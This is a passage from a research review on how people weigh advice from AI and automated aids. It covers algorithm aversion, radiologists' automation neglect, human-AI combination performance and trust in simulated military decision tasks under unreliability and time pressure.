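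The best weighting also depends on whether the analyst and the AI tend to go wrong on the same photographs. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the AI that is off by 10 should get all the weight. The analyst's estimate contains the AI's errors plus some extra ones, so it adds no information.

The measure doesn't work when the advice matches the person's first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero, even though agreement should often make the person more confident. It also needs numbers, so it can't score a choice between "hostile" and "civil" unless the operator states a probability. An average of 45 per cent might mean that everyone moved about halfway, or that nearly half the group adopted the advice and the rest ignored it.

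### Abandoning an algorithm and preferring one

Simple formulas often forecast better than experts, yet people often choose the expert. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether seeing a formula make mistakes turns people against it. In their main task, participants played a business school admissions officer and used past students' files to predict how each had ranked in the class. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

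In a first round of predictions about 15 students, some participants saw how well the model did, some saw how well they did themselves, some saw both, and some skipped the round. Everyone then chose either the model's predictions or their own for all of the next ten students, and the chosen predictions determined a bonus of up to $10.

People who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even though its predictions were off by about 22 percentile points on average and theirs by about 27. The same effect appeared when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task on which the model made about half as much error as they did. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's results and the human results. The 610 who saw the model do better were still among the least likely to choose it.

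In the first study, people's confidence in the model was about 3.0 on a five-point scale if they hadn't seen its results and about 2.5 if they had. Some loss of confidence is reasonable after seeing a model miss by 22 points, especially for anyone who had expected it to be nearly perfect. But seeing their own larger errors made no clear difference to people's confidence in themselves. This left them about equally confident in the model and themselves, and most people who were equally confident in both chose the human.

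Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looked like the opposite. They used the judge-advisor design and gave everyone the same advice, but told some participants that it came from other people and others that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the advice was an average of earlier participants' guesses. Participants gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

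| Task | Weight when the advice came from "people" | Weight when it came from "an algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight from a photograph | 30% | 45% |
| Predicting a song's place in the charts | 21% | 37% |
| Predicting how someone would rate a possible date | 26% | 38% |

Researchers did not expect this result. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 of them to predict the outcome of the dating experiment, they expected participants to give 14 points less weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from other people.

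The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments were designed differently. Logg's participants had never seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst's participants who hadn't seen the model's results either preferred it or were about evenly split. Logg's participants were also comparing an algorithm with other people, whereas most of Dietvorst's were comparing it with themselves. To test how much this mattered, Logg and colleagues reused Dietvorst's airline task without showing any past results. They found that 88 per cent of participants chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, and 66 per cent chose it over their own.

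People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice was one person's guess and the algorithm's advice was the average of 314 guesses. Participants should have moved their own estimates about halfway towards the single guess and nearly all the way towards the average. They moved 24 per cent of the way towards the single guess and 34 per cent of the way towards the average, so the shortfall was much larger for the algorithm.

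Logg and colleagues also tested 70 people who worked in US national security, mostly government employees and contractors. The participants made the same weight estimate and three forecasts, about car sales, sanctions over a cyber attack, and Brexit. Unlike the general public, they relied little on advice, however it was labelled. They were also less accurate than members of the public who received the "algorithm" advice. The evidence that discounting advice made them much less accurate is weaker than the evidence that they discounted it, because the accuracy result rests on only three events and the advice was poor on one of them. It put the chance of sanctions at 12 per cent, but they were imposed two days before the deadline.

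Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Long use can also increase acceptance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI software to detect blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30 per cent of the cases the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12 per cent.

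The radiologists had presumably seen the software make mistakes in that time, but they kept using it. Unlike Dietvorst's participants, they could overrule it on one scan and follow it on the next. It is less clear whether they had learned when to trust it or had just stopped questioning its advice, since the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the same period. Individual radiologists also varied widely around the average, with some rejecting half of the flagged cases and others accepting nearly all of them.

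### Doctors with an AI and information of their own

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested whether doctors give an AI's advice the right weight. This requires knowing what each doctor would have concluded without the AI and what was really wrong with the patient. The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients and state the probability of various conditions. The AI, an image classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays, gave its own probabilities. The researchers used the combined assessments of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answers.

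The radiologists worked under four conditions, seeing the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the scan, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. The researchers compared the four conditions to measure how much the AI and the history each added.

In part of the experiment, the same radiologist read the same patient's X-ray with and without the AI, usually at least two weeks apart so that the radiologist would not remember the earlier answer. The researchers estimated how likely a condition was for each combination of the radiologist's unassisted probability and the AI's. This estimate was the answer a person would reach by combining the two perfectly, allowing for any overlap. The researchers then compared it with the answers radiologists gave when they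 could see the AI's figure.

The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, even though they moved their probabilities towards the AI's. Showing them the clinical history did improve their diagnoses. With the AI's predictions, diagnoses improved when the prediction was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain. The predictions also improved the diagnoses of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident.

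More information can't make people worse off on average if they weigh it correctly, so the radiologists must have made mistakes in combining it. Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes together best explained the results. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's probability as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

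One person can make both of these mistakes, even though they seem to have opposite effects. Suppose that half of a group of patients have a condition, and that a radiologist and an AI each estimate from the same X-ray that a patient has a 70 per cent chance of having it. If they relied on different features of the X-ray, the correct combined figure is 84 per cent. If they both relied on the same shadow, it stays at 70. A radiologist who treats the AI's evidence as independent but counts it at half strength ends up at 78 per cent, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

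Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that people who only underweight the AI still make better decisions with it than without it, because they move part of the way towards good evidence. But treating shared evidence as independent, and so counting it twice, can make their decisions worse than if they had no AI at all. An air defence operator who sees a classifier's label next to the radar track it came from is in much the same position as the radiologist. Urging that operator to trust the AI more would correct the underweighting but could make the double counting worse.

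The researchers then worked out who should decide each case. For most patients, the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. It was rarely a radiologist who could see the AI's answer. If radiologists combined the information correctly, assisted diagnosis would be best for many more patients. One of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, later co-wrote an editorial calling for radiologists and AI to have more separate roles. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* quotes him saying radiology is "stuck between distrust and dependence".

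This is probably the most useful laboratory evidence for military purposes, because it involves professionals doing their own job with information that the AI lacks. The correct answers came from a panel of five specialists, who can be wrong, but the results held when the researchers defined the correct answer in other ways. The 2023 working paper had not been peer reviewed, but Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report the same two mistakes in a revised version. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people change their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found automation neglect.

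### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

The radiologists' failure to benefit from a good AI was not unusual. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, where about 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

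| Comparison | Average effect of combining human and AI |
|---|---|
| Against people alone | +0.64 |
| Against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Against the better of the two, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| Against the better of the two, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People working with an AI usually did better than people working alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination did better than either.

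Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time. People identified 81 per cent of bird images correctly alone and 90 per cent with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to follow the AI every time.

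A rough calculation supports this explanation. If the errors of the people and the AI were unrelated, either the person or the AI, or both, would have been right on about 95 per cent of the birds and 88 per cent of the reviews. People got most of the way to that maximum with the birds. With the reviews, the right answer was available nearly as often, but people couldn't tell which source was right.

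The results also depended on the type of task. When people chose between fixed options, as in most military decisions in this report, people and AI together did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did 0.19 better, although that gain could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

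Results vary a lot around these averages, and the experiments are from before mid-2023. If the pattern still holds, better AI would increase the number of tasks on which a person's involvement lowers accuracy. But "the better of the two" is a demanding comparison, because an operator often cannot know in advance whether the person or the AI will do better in that day's conditions. And where law or policy requires a person to decide, the AI cannot act alone, so the comparison with people alone matters more.

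### Judging a language model by its wording

A large language model usually answers in sentences, without the probability that a classifier can display next to its label, so readers have to guess from the text how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people do this. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, models that are now old. Each person saw 40 answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each was correct.

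The researchers also extracted each model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, and hid it from the participants. They then took pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and checked how often the right answer was rated higher by the model's internal confidence and by people who had read its normal explanations. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Internal confidence scored 75 to 78 per cent, but people scored only 59 to 60 per cent. Internal confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that their explanations did not convey.

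People also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions. Part of the overestimate may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They spread them across levels of model confidence, so questions that were hard for the models made up a larger share than usual. A person who expected a model's normal accuracy would then seem overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

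In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence and "I am sure" raised it. Longer explanations also raised confidence, but they did not help people pick out the correct answers. People scored 54 per cent on the paired comparison with long explanations and 57 per cent with only a short statement of confidence, a difference small enough to be chance. A staff officer could therefore give more weight to a fluent one-page summary than to a one-line answer that is just as reliable.

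Participants also answered the exam questions themselves after seeing the model's answers, and they agreed with it 82 per cent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model was right 39 per cent of the time. Most had no specialist knowledge and no second source, so they had little basis for overruling the model. An intelligence analyst with other reports to hand should do better, but the radiologists' results suggest that people with more information don't always use it well.

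### From one adviser to an operations room

These experiments can show cause because the researchers control what each participant sees. Logg and colleagues gave everyone identical advice and randomly changed only the label, so the label must have caused the difference in how much weight people gave the advice. Studies of real deployments rarely allow such a firm conclusion. In the hospital that introduced AI for lung scans, for example, workload and experience changed along with the radiologists' acceptance of the software.

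The experiments gain this control by using decisions that hardly matter to the people making them. Dietvorst's participants stood to lose a few dollars, and Logg's stood to miss a better chance of winning a raffle. The results don't indicate whether fear of killing the wrong people is more likely to make an operator check the advice more carefully or feel more tempted to follow the system and share the blame.

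The adviser also stays the same throughout a typical session. Dietvorst's participants could treat the model's first 15 forecasts as a guide to the next ten, because nobody was trying to mislead the model. Losing confidence quickly after a few mistakes cost those participants money, but it may be the right response for an operator whose AI may have got worse, and could save a ship.

Participants usually work alone, with no superior present and no colleague who has already endorsed the AI's answer. In a command post, a junior operator may accept the AI's answer because a superior has accepted it, and an experiment with one person at a screen would not detect this.

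Most of the experiments also gave people one piece of advice to weigh against their own estimate, and the weight-of-advice formula allows for only one adviser. Suppose the analyst who counted 40 vehicles hears 60 from the AI and 30 from a patrol, and settles on 42. The analyst may have moved 10 per cent of the way towards the AI and ignored the patrol, or moved 40 per cent of the way towards the AI and 60 per cent towards the patrol. To tell which happened, a researcher has to vary the sources separately over many cases, as Agarwal and colleagues did by giving or withholding the AI's probabilities and the clinical history in every combination.

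## Simulated military tasks with aids that are sometimes wrong

An air defence operator can look at the radar track behind a label, and usually has other work to do at the same time. Most advice-taking experiments include neither raw data to check nor competing work. In simulated military tasks, researchers give participants a raw source, such as a map or a table of vehicle data, and an aid that interprets the same material. They program the aid to be wrong in a set share of cases, and many add a second task that competes for attention.

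Because the researchers know when the aid is wrong, they can measure separately how often participants accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. A single score combines these two mistakes. Suppose an aid is right in 80 cases out of 100, and each case offers two choices. A participant who accepts everything scores 80. Another who accepts 70 of the 80 right answers and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones also scores 80. The two would need quite different training, because the first never checks the aid's answers, while the second checks them but rejects as many right answers as wrong ones.

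### Aids that organise and aids that recommend

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, had 18 people decide which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit, while handling a second task. An information aid organised the relevant data and left the choice to the participant. Three decision aids recommended engagements and left the participant varying amounts of choice. The aids were right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time.

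When the aids were right, people decided faster than without them. When an 80 per cent reliable aid was wrong, accuracy fell more with the decision aids than with the information aid. At 60 per cent reliability, both kinds of aid reduced accuracy.

The likely reason is that someone with an information aid still has to make the choice, and may notice while doing so that the data look odd, whereas someone with a recommendation can follow it without working through the choice. This fits the earlier distinction between accepting a description of the situation and accepting advice about what to do. The protection is limited, because a wrong distance in a table looks like any other distance. The researchers advised designers who cannot guarantee a fully reliable decision aid to provide information support instead, or at least a way to inspect the raw data. The study had 18 participants, so the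 direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

### What "unknown" means on a rifle sight

Some armies have tested devices that let a soldier query a target's transponder before firing. If a friendly transponder responds, the target is a friend. If nothing responds, the device reports "unknown", and the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder.

In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested how people use an aid's ambiguous answer of "unknown". Their 24 participants identified simulated soldiers with and without the aid, whose reliability varied. The researchers told half the participants how reliable it was. They measured reliance by response bias, which is how readily a person calls a target hostile, regardless of how well they can tell targets apart. A person who relies on the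 aid properly should be more willing to shoot at an "unknown" target when that answer is more likely to mean an enemy.

Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their bias more appropriately than those who had to work it out. In the questionnaire results, participants' trust in the aid was related both to how reliable they believed it was and to how much they relied on it, but their belief about its reliability did not predict their reliance.

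The share of "unknown" readings that are hostile depends on how many of the people in the area are enemies, which limits the simple remedy of telling soldiers the figure. In an invented example, one friendly transponder in five is broken and half of the 100 people in an area are enemies. The device shows "unknown" for all 50 enemies and for the 10 friends with broken transponders, so 83 per cent of the unknowns are hostile. If the patrol moves to an area where only 20 in 100 are enemies, the unknowns are 20 enemies and 16 friends, and the figure drops to 56 per cent, although the device works as before. A soldier who still has 83 per cent in mind would be too ready to fire.

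### How bad an aid can be before it does harm

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon combined 35 results from 20 studies of aids that diagnose a situation or raise an alert. They plotted how much each aid helped against how reliable it was, and estimated that people did worse with an aid than without one when it was less than about 70 per cent reliable.

In theory there should be no such threshold, because even weak evidence helps people who give it little enough weight. The harm must come from how people use a poor aid, including the time and attention they spend on it.

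Workload seems to matter. Wickens and Dixon found that performance depended more on the aid's reliability when people were busy. People with time to spare kept looking at the raw data, which protected them from a bad aid, while busy people relied on the aid and did about as well as it did. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, an experiment on cockpit traffic alerts, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) add that people may keep depending on an aid below the reliability threshold even when they would do better to ignore it.

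The 70 per cent figure has become a rough rule of thumb. It is an average over 20 studies, so it doesn't account for how well a particular operator performs unaided. An aid that is right 65 per cent of the time could help someone who is guessing but hinder an expert. Like any single accuracy figure, the 70 per cent figure also combines misses and false alarms. If one aircraft in 100 is hostile, an aid that never raises an alert is right 99 per cent of the time but misses every hostile aircraft.

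The 70 per cent threshold has also shaped later research. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment on uncrewed vehicles that included a display of the aid's confidence. The aid was right 75 per cent of the time, a rate chosen partly because it is above 70. If other researchers choose the same way, fewer experiments will show what people do with an aid that is right less than 70 per cent of the time.

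### Noticing that an aid has changed

Most of these studies keep the aid's reliability constant for a whole block of cases. In the field, it can change without warning because of the weather, the sensors or the enemy. A group at the University of Western Australia and Curtin University ran three experiments on whether people notice these changes. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the results for 240 students.

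The students used a set of rules to classify ships on a display into six types. For each ship, they gave their own answer and their confidence in it, saw the aid's answer, and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the right answer and estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. Nobody warned them that the aid's reliability would change.

| Experiment | How often the aid was right |
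|---|---|
| First | 90% or 60% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 ships |
| Second | 75% throughout, or alternating between 95% and 55% every 40 ships |
| Third | 90% for 40 ships, then 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships, then 90% for 80 ships |

On average, the students' estimates of the aid's reliability moved towards the true value but never fully caught up with it. They also jumped in response to the aid's latest answer. The estimates of someone who gave every past answer equal weight would differ in both respects, and a model built on that assumption was the best fit for very few students.

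The model that fitted best overall has a person keep two running estimates of the aid's reliability. After each ship, both move towards 100 per cent if the aid was right and towards zero if it was wrong:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. One estimate changes slowly, with a learning rate of about 0.03 in several of the groups, and the other changes fast, with a learning rate of about 0.35. The person normally reports the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than about 30 points.

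At those rates, the slow estimate takes about 23 ships to move halfway to a new level of reliability. In the second experiment, the aid's reliability changed again after 40 ships, by which point the slow estimate would have moved about 70 per cent of the way. In some groups the slow rate was nearer 0.01, so moving halfway would take about 69 ships.

The fast estimate produces the jumps. For example, a hypothetical student with these rates who started with both estimates at 80 per cent would report 78 per cent after one error by the aid. After a second error in a row, the gap between the estimates would exceed the threshold and the report would fall to 34 per cent. If the aid then got one ship right, the gap would close and the report would return to 76 per cent.

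The sharp drop is understandable, but the recovery comes too soon, because two errors followed by a right answer are still about 14 times as likely from an aid whose accuracy has fallen to 50 per cent as from one that is right 90 per cent of the time. An operator who behaved like this student would disregard a good warning after one correct answer.

Students differed a great deal, so the average describes some of them poorly. Strickland and colleagues could identify a clear best model for 83 per cent of the students. Within that group, between 9 and 37 per cent, depending on the condition, seemed to keep the same estimate of the aid's accuracy until they had enough evidence that it was wrong, and then changed it in a single step. Between 7 and 47 per cent were best described by a model with no learning. The 47 per cent came from the condition where the aid's accuracy dropped from 90 to 70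 per cent for 40 ships and then recovered. A decline of that size is quite plausible for a classifier in bad weather.

Some of those students may have been bored, although the researchers had already excluded 20 others who seemed disengaged from the ratings. On the other hand, everyone had to think about the aid's reliability after every ship and always learned who had been right, which is more help than an operator gets. In a Dalhousie University experiment without such feedback, trust did not recover as the aid improved. The university's post about it, *Most people dont trust automation and it gets worse*, points out that participants who weren't checking the aid themselves could not know it had improved.

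### From estimating reliability to relying on the aid

An accurate estimate of an aid's reliability is only useful if people act on it. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, the original report of the second and third ship experiments, compared the students' estimates with whether they accepted the aid's advice. Students were more likely to accept it when they rated the aid's reliability above their own, which is a sensible way to choose between two answers.

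After the aid had been unreliable, however, students underrated it even when it was performing well again. Their ratings of the aid also matched their acceptance of its advice less closely. A supervisor who asks an operator how well the aid is working would therefore get a less useful answer after it has failed, when the supervisor would most want to know.

In a study of uncrewed vehicles, people's trust in an aid followed its reliability more closely than their checking of its advice did. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) asked 193 people, mostly students, to choose between two vehicles for each of 120 missions. An aid recommended one after weighing travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. It was fully correct on either 65 or 90 per cent of missions. On the others, it left out a hazard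 on the map or miscalculated the hazard's effect, and participants could find both kinds of error by checking. The researchers told participants that the aid was "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable".

Participants trusted the better aid more, rating their trust at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.3 for the worse one. But among participants who saw a full breakdown of the aid's calculations, those with the better aid caught 65 per cent of its wrong recommendations, while those with the worse aid caught 76 per cent. With a less detailed display, there was no clear difference. Lack of time doesn't explain the misses well, because participants had 60 seconds for each mission and their correct decisions took about 14 seconds with the better aid and 17 with the worse one.

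Checking a good aid less is reasonable up to a point. If every fault had produced a wrong recommendation, then at these rates people would have accepted about 3.5 mistakes per 100 missions with the better aid and 8.4 with the worse one. Some faults left the recommendation correct, so the real numbers were lower. The better aid was still preferable, even though its users were worse at noticing its mistakes.

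Trained military pilots took even less notice of differences in the automation's accuracy. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. The aviators tracked a target, managed resources, monitored systems and handled communications at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to automation on their own initiative or when prompted after their performance dropped. The automation was about 70 per cent accurate in two of the four trials and 90 per cent in the other two.

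Neither the aid's accuracy nor participants' trust in it, whether measured beforehand or after each trial, made a significant difference to how much they used it. The type of task mattered more. Participants chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high, which fits Wickens and Dixon's conclusion that busy people rely on an aid.

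Each trial lasted about five minutes, and the researchers varied accuracy by changing the automation's response times and error margins, so some aviators may never have noticed a difference. With 17 people, the study could also have missed a modest effect. Turning automation on also differs somewhat from accepting a recommendation about a target. Still, the study is a reason not to use a trust questionnaire to predict what aircrew will do.

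### When the advice is always right

People may neglect an aid because it has been wrong before. Scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of California, Santa Barbara tested whether better advice would prevent this neglect. The Army Research Laboratory's *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019) describes their online game, which resembled the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, players chose whether to cooperate with their co-players or defect, and they earned points for good decisions. An AI system offered a suggestion, but players had to open it themselves.

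In some versions of the game, the AI always suggested the best move, and in others it was designed to make some mistakes. According to James Schaffer, one of the scientists, two-thirds of players' decisions differed from the AI's suggestions, regardless of how many mistakes it made.

The two-thirds figure also counts cases where a player never opened the advice but chose differently from it, so it does not show that people read perfect advice and rejected it two-thirds of the time. If each round offered only two moves, someone choosing at random would have disagreed about half the time. A rate of two-thirds suggests that many players kept to a strategy of their own that differed systematically from the best one.

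Players who said beforehand that they were more familiar with the game used the AI less, however accurate it was. They also scored significantly worse than players who reported less familiarity. When the AI gave reasons for its suggestions, these more familiar players agreed with it no more often and became less aware of what was happening in the game. The least competent players were the most likely to say afterwards that they trusted the AI.

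Hutchinson's students also compared the aid with themselves, which only works if people judge both fairly well. An operator who overrates their own skill can judge the AI accurately and still ignore it too often. Making the AI more accurate does little to help such a person, but accurate feedback on their own performance might help more. The game had no enemy, no crew and no meaningful time limit, so it is weak evidence about how many soldiers would behave this way.

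### When nobody can check the advice

People can also defer to random advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants a rapid series of eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to recall what the mark had been. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants beforehand that mistakes could kill children.

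In the first experiment, with 135 people, initial answers were right 72 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer in 58 per cent of cases, and accuracy fell to 54 per cent. Those who changed their answers had initially been less confident than those who kept them.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, a 2026 study of explanations for drone operators, measures how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right, and how often they keep their own answer when they were right and it was wrong. These measures help interpret Holbrook's result. If initial accuracy was also 72 per cent in the cases where the robot disagreed, Holbrook's figures imply that participants corrected about 72 per cent of their wrong answers but kept only about 47 per cent of their right ones. On these figures, participants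 were still thinking for themselves, since they gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, but they started with so many more right answers that switching made them less accurate overall in these cases.

It is debatable whether this counts as "overtrust". The robot told participants that it could make mistakes but not that it was guessing, and they never learned who had been right. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time should defer to an independent adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time, and participants could not rule out that the robot was that accurate. The experiment therefore measures how much weight people give an AI by default when they are unsure and can't check it. That weight was high, which is worrying for any system that goes into service before its users have seen its track record.

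Holbrook's participants and Schaffer's players seem to have made opposite mistakes, but in very different situations. Schaffer's players had their own ideas about the game and had to ask for advice, while Holbrook's participants were relying on a fading memory and a robot that gave advice without being asked. An air defence operator could be in either position on the same shift, depending on how clear the radar picture is.

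### Students and programmed errors

Most of this evidence comes from students who had used the aid for an hour or two. Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge that novices differ from experts in motivation, skill and cognitive ability. These studies cannot show whether years of looking at raw radar data make an operator better at spotting a wrong label, or more inclined to leave routine labels unchecked. Survey experiments such as *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares West Point cadets with the public, address whether military training changes how people treat AI advice.

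Experience does not seem to remove the basic problem. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) found that professional controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than without it, but their performance got significantly worse when the automation was imperfect. They also felt more confident about managing without the automation when it was imperfect than when it was reliable, so they had noticed its faults but could not avoid the drop in performance.

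The more serious limitation may be that researchers program their aids to be wrong far more often than an armed force would want, so that they can collect enough data. In a session of 120 decisions, an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time makes about 12 errors. If it were right 99.9 per cent of the time, 89 per cent of participants would never see an error. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how an operator reacts to the first failure after months of reliable use.

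The errors programmed into simulated aids often fall at random, while real systems tend to fail on difficult cases, where people also struggle. Suppose an aid and an operator are each right on 95 per cent of easy targets and 55 per cent of hard ones, and half of the targets are hard. Each is then right 75 per cent of the time overall. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 6 per cent of targets. Because both struggle with the hard ones, they are both wrong on about 10 per cent. An experiment with random errors therefore overstates how well an operator would guard against a real aid's errors.

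*Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 simulation of ships avoiding collisions, makes the aid err more often when the safest turn is harder to judge. Other recent work keeps the older method of programming a set reliability. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), people in virtual reality identify targets from a drone with either an AI that answers instantly and has a programmed reliability of 78 per cent, or a slower one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, found that about a third of the studies simulated the AI instead of using a real system. It warns that a simulated AI may not reproduce how a real one behaves, or how people behave with it.

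The simulations of 2025 and 2026 updated the military setting more than they updated the aid. The results from Army aviators support the older findings that workload increases reliance and that stated trust is a poor guide to use, but the aviators' indifference to a 20-point gap in accuracy is hard to reconcile with a sharp threshold at 70 per cent. These designs also barely address how a language model can be right about a unit's location and wrong about its strength in the same fluent paragraph. The person has to decide which sentences to check, and a single programmed error rate cannot represent that choice.

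## Experiments on time pressure and on chains of decisions

Gegoff's participants had 60 seconds for each mission and used about a quarter of that time. An air defence operator with 15 seconds and several aircraft on the screen does not have time to read all the information.

### What a deadline changes

People cope with too little time in three main ways, according to the research that Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) summarise in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System*. They work faster (acceleration), concentrate on the information that seems most important (filtering), or ignore some information altogether (omission). The operator with the unidentified aircraft might glance at the track instead of studying it, look at speed but not altitude, and never open the flight schedule.

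All three habits favour information that is already summarised. The operator can read the label "military" in under a second, but needs several sweeps of the radar to see whether the aircraft is descending. The label can therefore affect the decision more when there is less time, even if the operator trusts the software no more than before.

Many researchers expect deadlines to make automation bias worse. Rosbach and colleagues (2024), who study AI advice for pathologists, suggest that time pressure may make the bias more frequent and stronger.

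Relying more on the AI is often the right response to a deadline. Suppose an analyst counting vehicles in a photograph is typically off by 10 when given a minute and by 20 when given ten seconds. The AI is off by 10 in both cases, and its errors are unrelated to the analyst's. The best weight for the AI's count then rises from 50 per cent to 80 per cent, and an analyst who stayed at 50 would be giving the AI too little weight. To tell whether greater reliance under pressure is a mistake, researchers therefore also need to know how well people would have done alone in the same time.

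### Aids used against the clock

Boussemart and colleagues asked 16 people, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to assign Tomahawk missiles to missions. A planning aid could produce a complete plan that broke no firm rules but usually wasn't the best one. Participants had five minutes in the relaxed version. In the pressured version, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again.

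The odds of calling on the aid were twice as high in the pressured version, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 3.4 times. Neither the quality of the plans nor the sequences of steps people used differed significantly. Part of the increase may not be due to time pressure, because participants who have to redo a plan have a reason to call on the aid again however much time they have.

Participants' comments afterwards suggest that pressure does not always push people towards automation. Several realised that they should have used the aid after the new orders arrived, but they had felt too pressed to think of it. Others refused to use it because the researchers had described its plans as imperfect. The participant with the best result in the pressured version accepted the aid's plan as good enough and then changed the assignment of one pair of missiles.

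Deadlines can improve results when the aid is better than the person. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes work by Rice and Keller (2009) in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow the aid and did as well as it would have alone, or better.

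Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found no such benefit. Their participants looked for forbidden items in X-ray images of luggage, with either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had a less reliable one. The aid gave its advice before participants inspected the image in one experiment and afterwards in the other.

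In the experiment where the advice came first, the shorter time limit made performance worse with or without an aid. In the other, where people made their own inspection before seeing any advice, it hurt only those working without an aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. The evidence on the order of advice is weaker than the evidence on time limits, because each order was tested in a separate experiment.

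The result still matters for air defence, where the software has usually labelled a track before the operator first looks at it. When the aid's advice came first, it did not offset the harm from the deadline. Showing the track first would mean hiding the label for a few seconds, which an operator might not accept with an aircraft approaching.

*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* reports an experiment on choosing uncrewed vehicles for missions. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an aid's advice. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and felt a higher workload. Showing more of the aid's reasoning improved accuracy but did not remove the harm from the shorter limit. Correct decisions in Gegoff's similar task took longer than 12 seconds on average, so the shorter limit probably gives people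 less time than they need.

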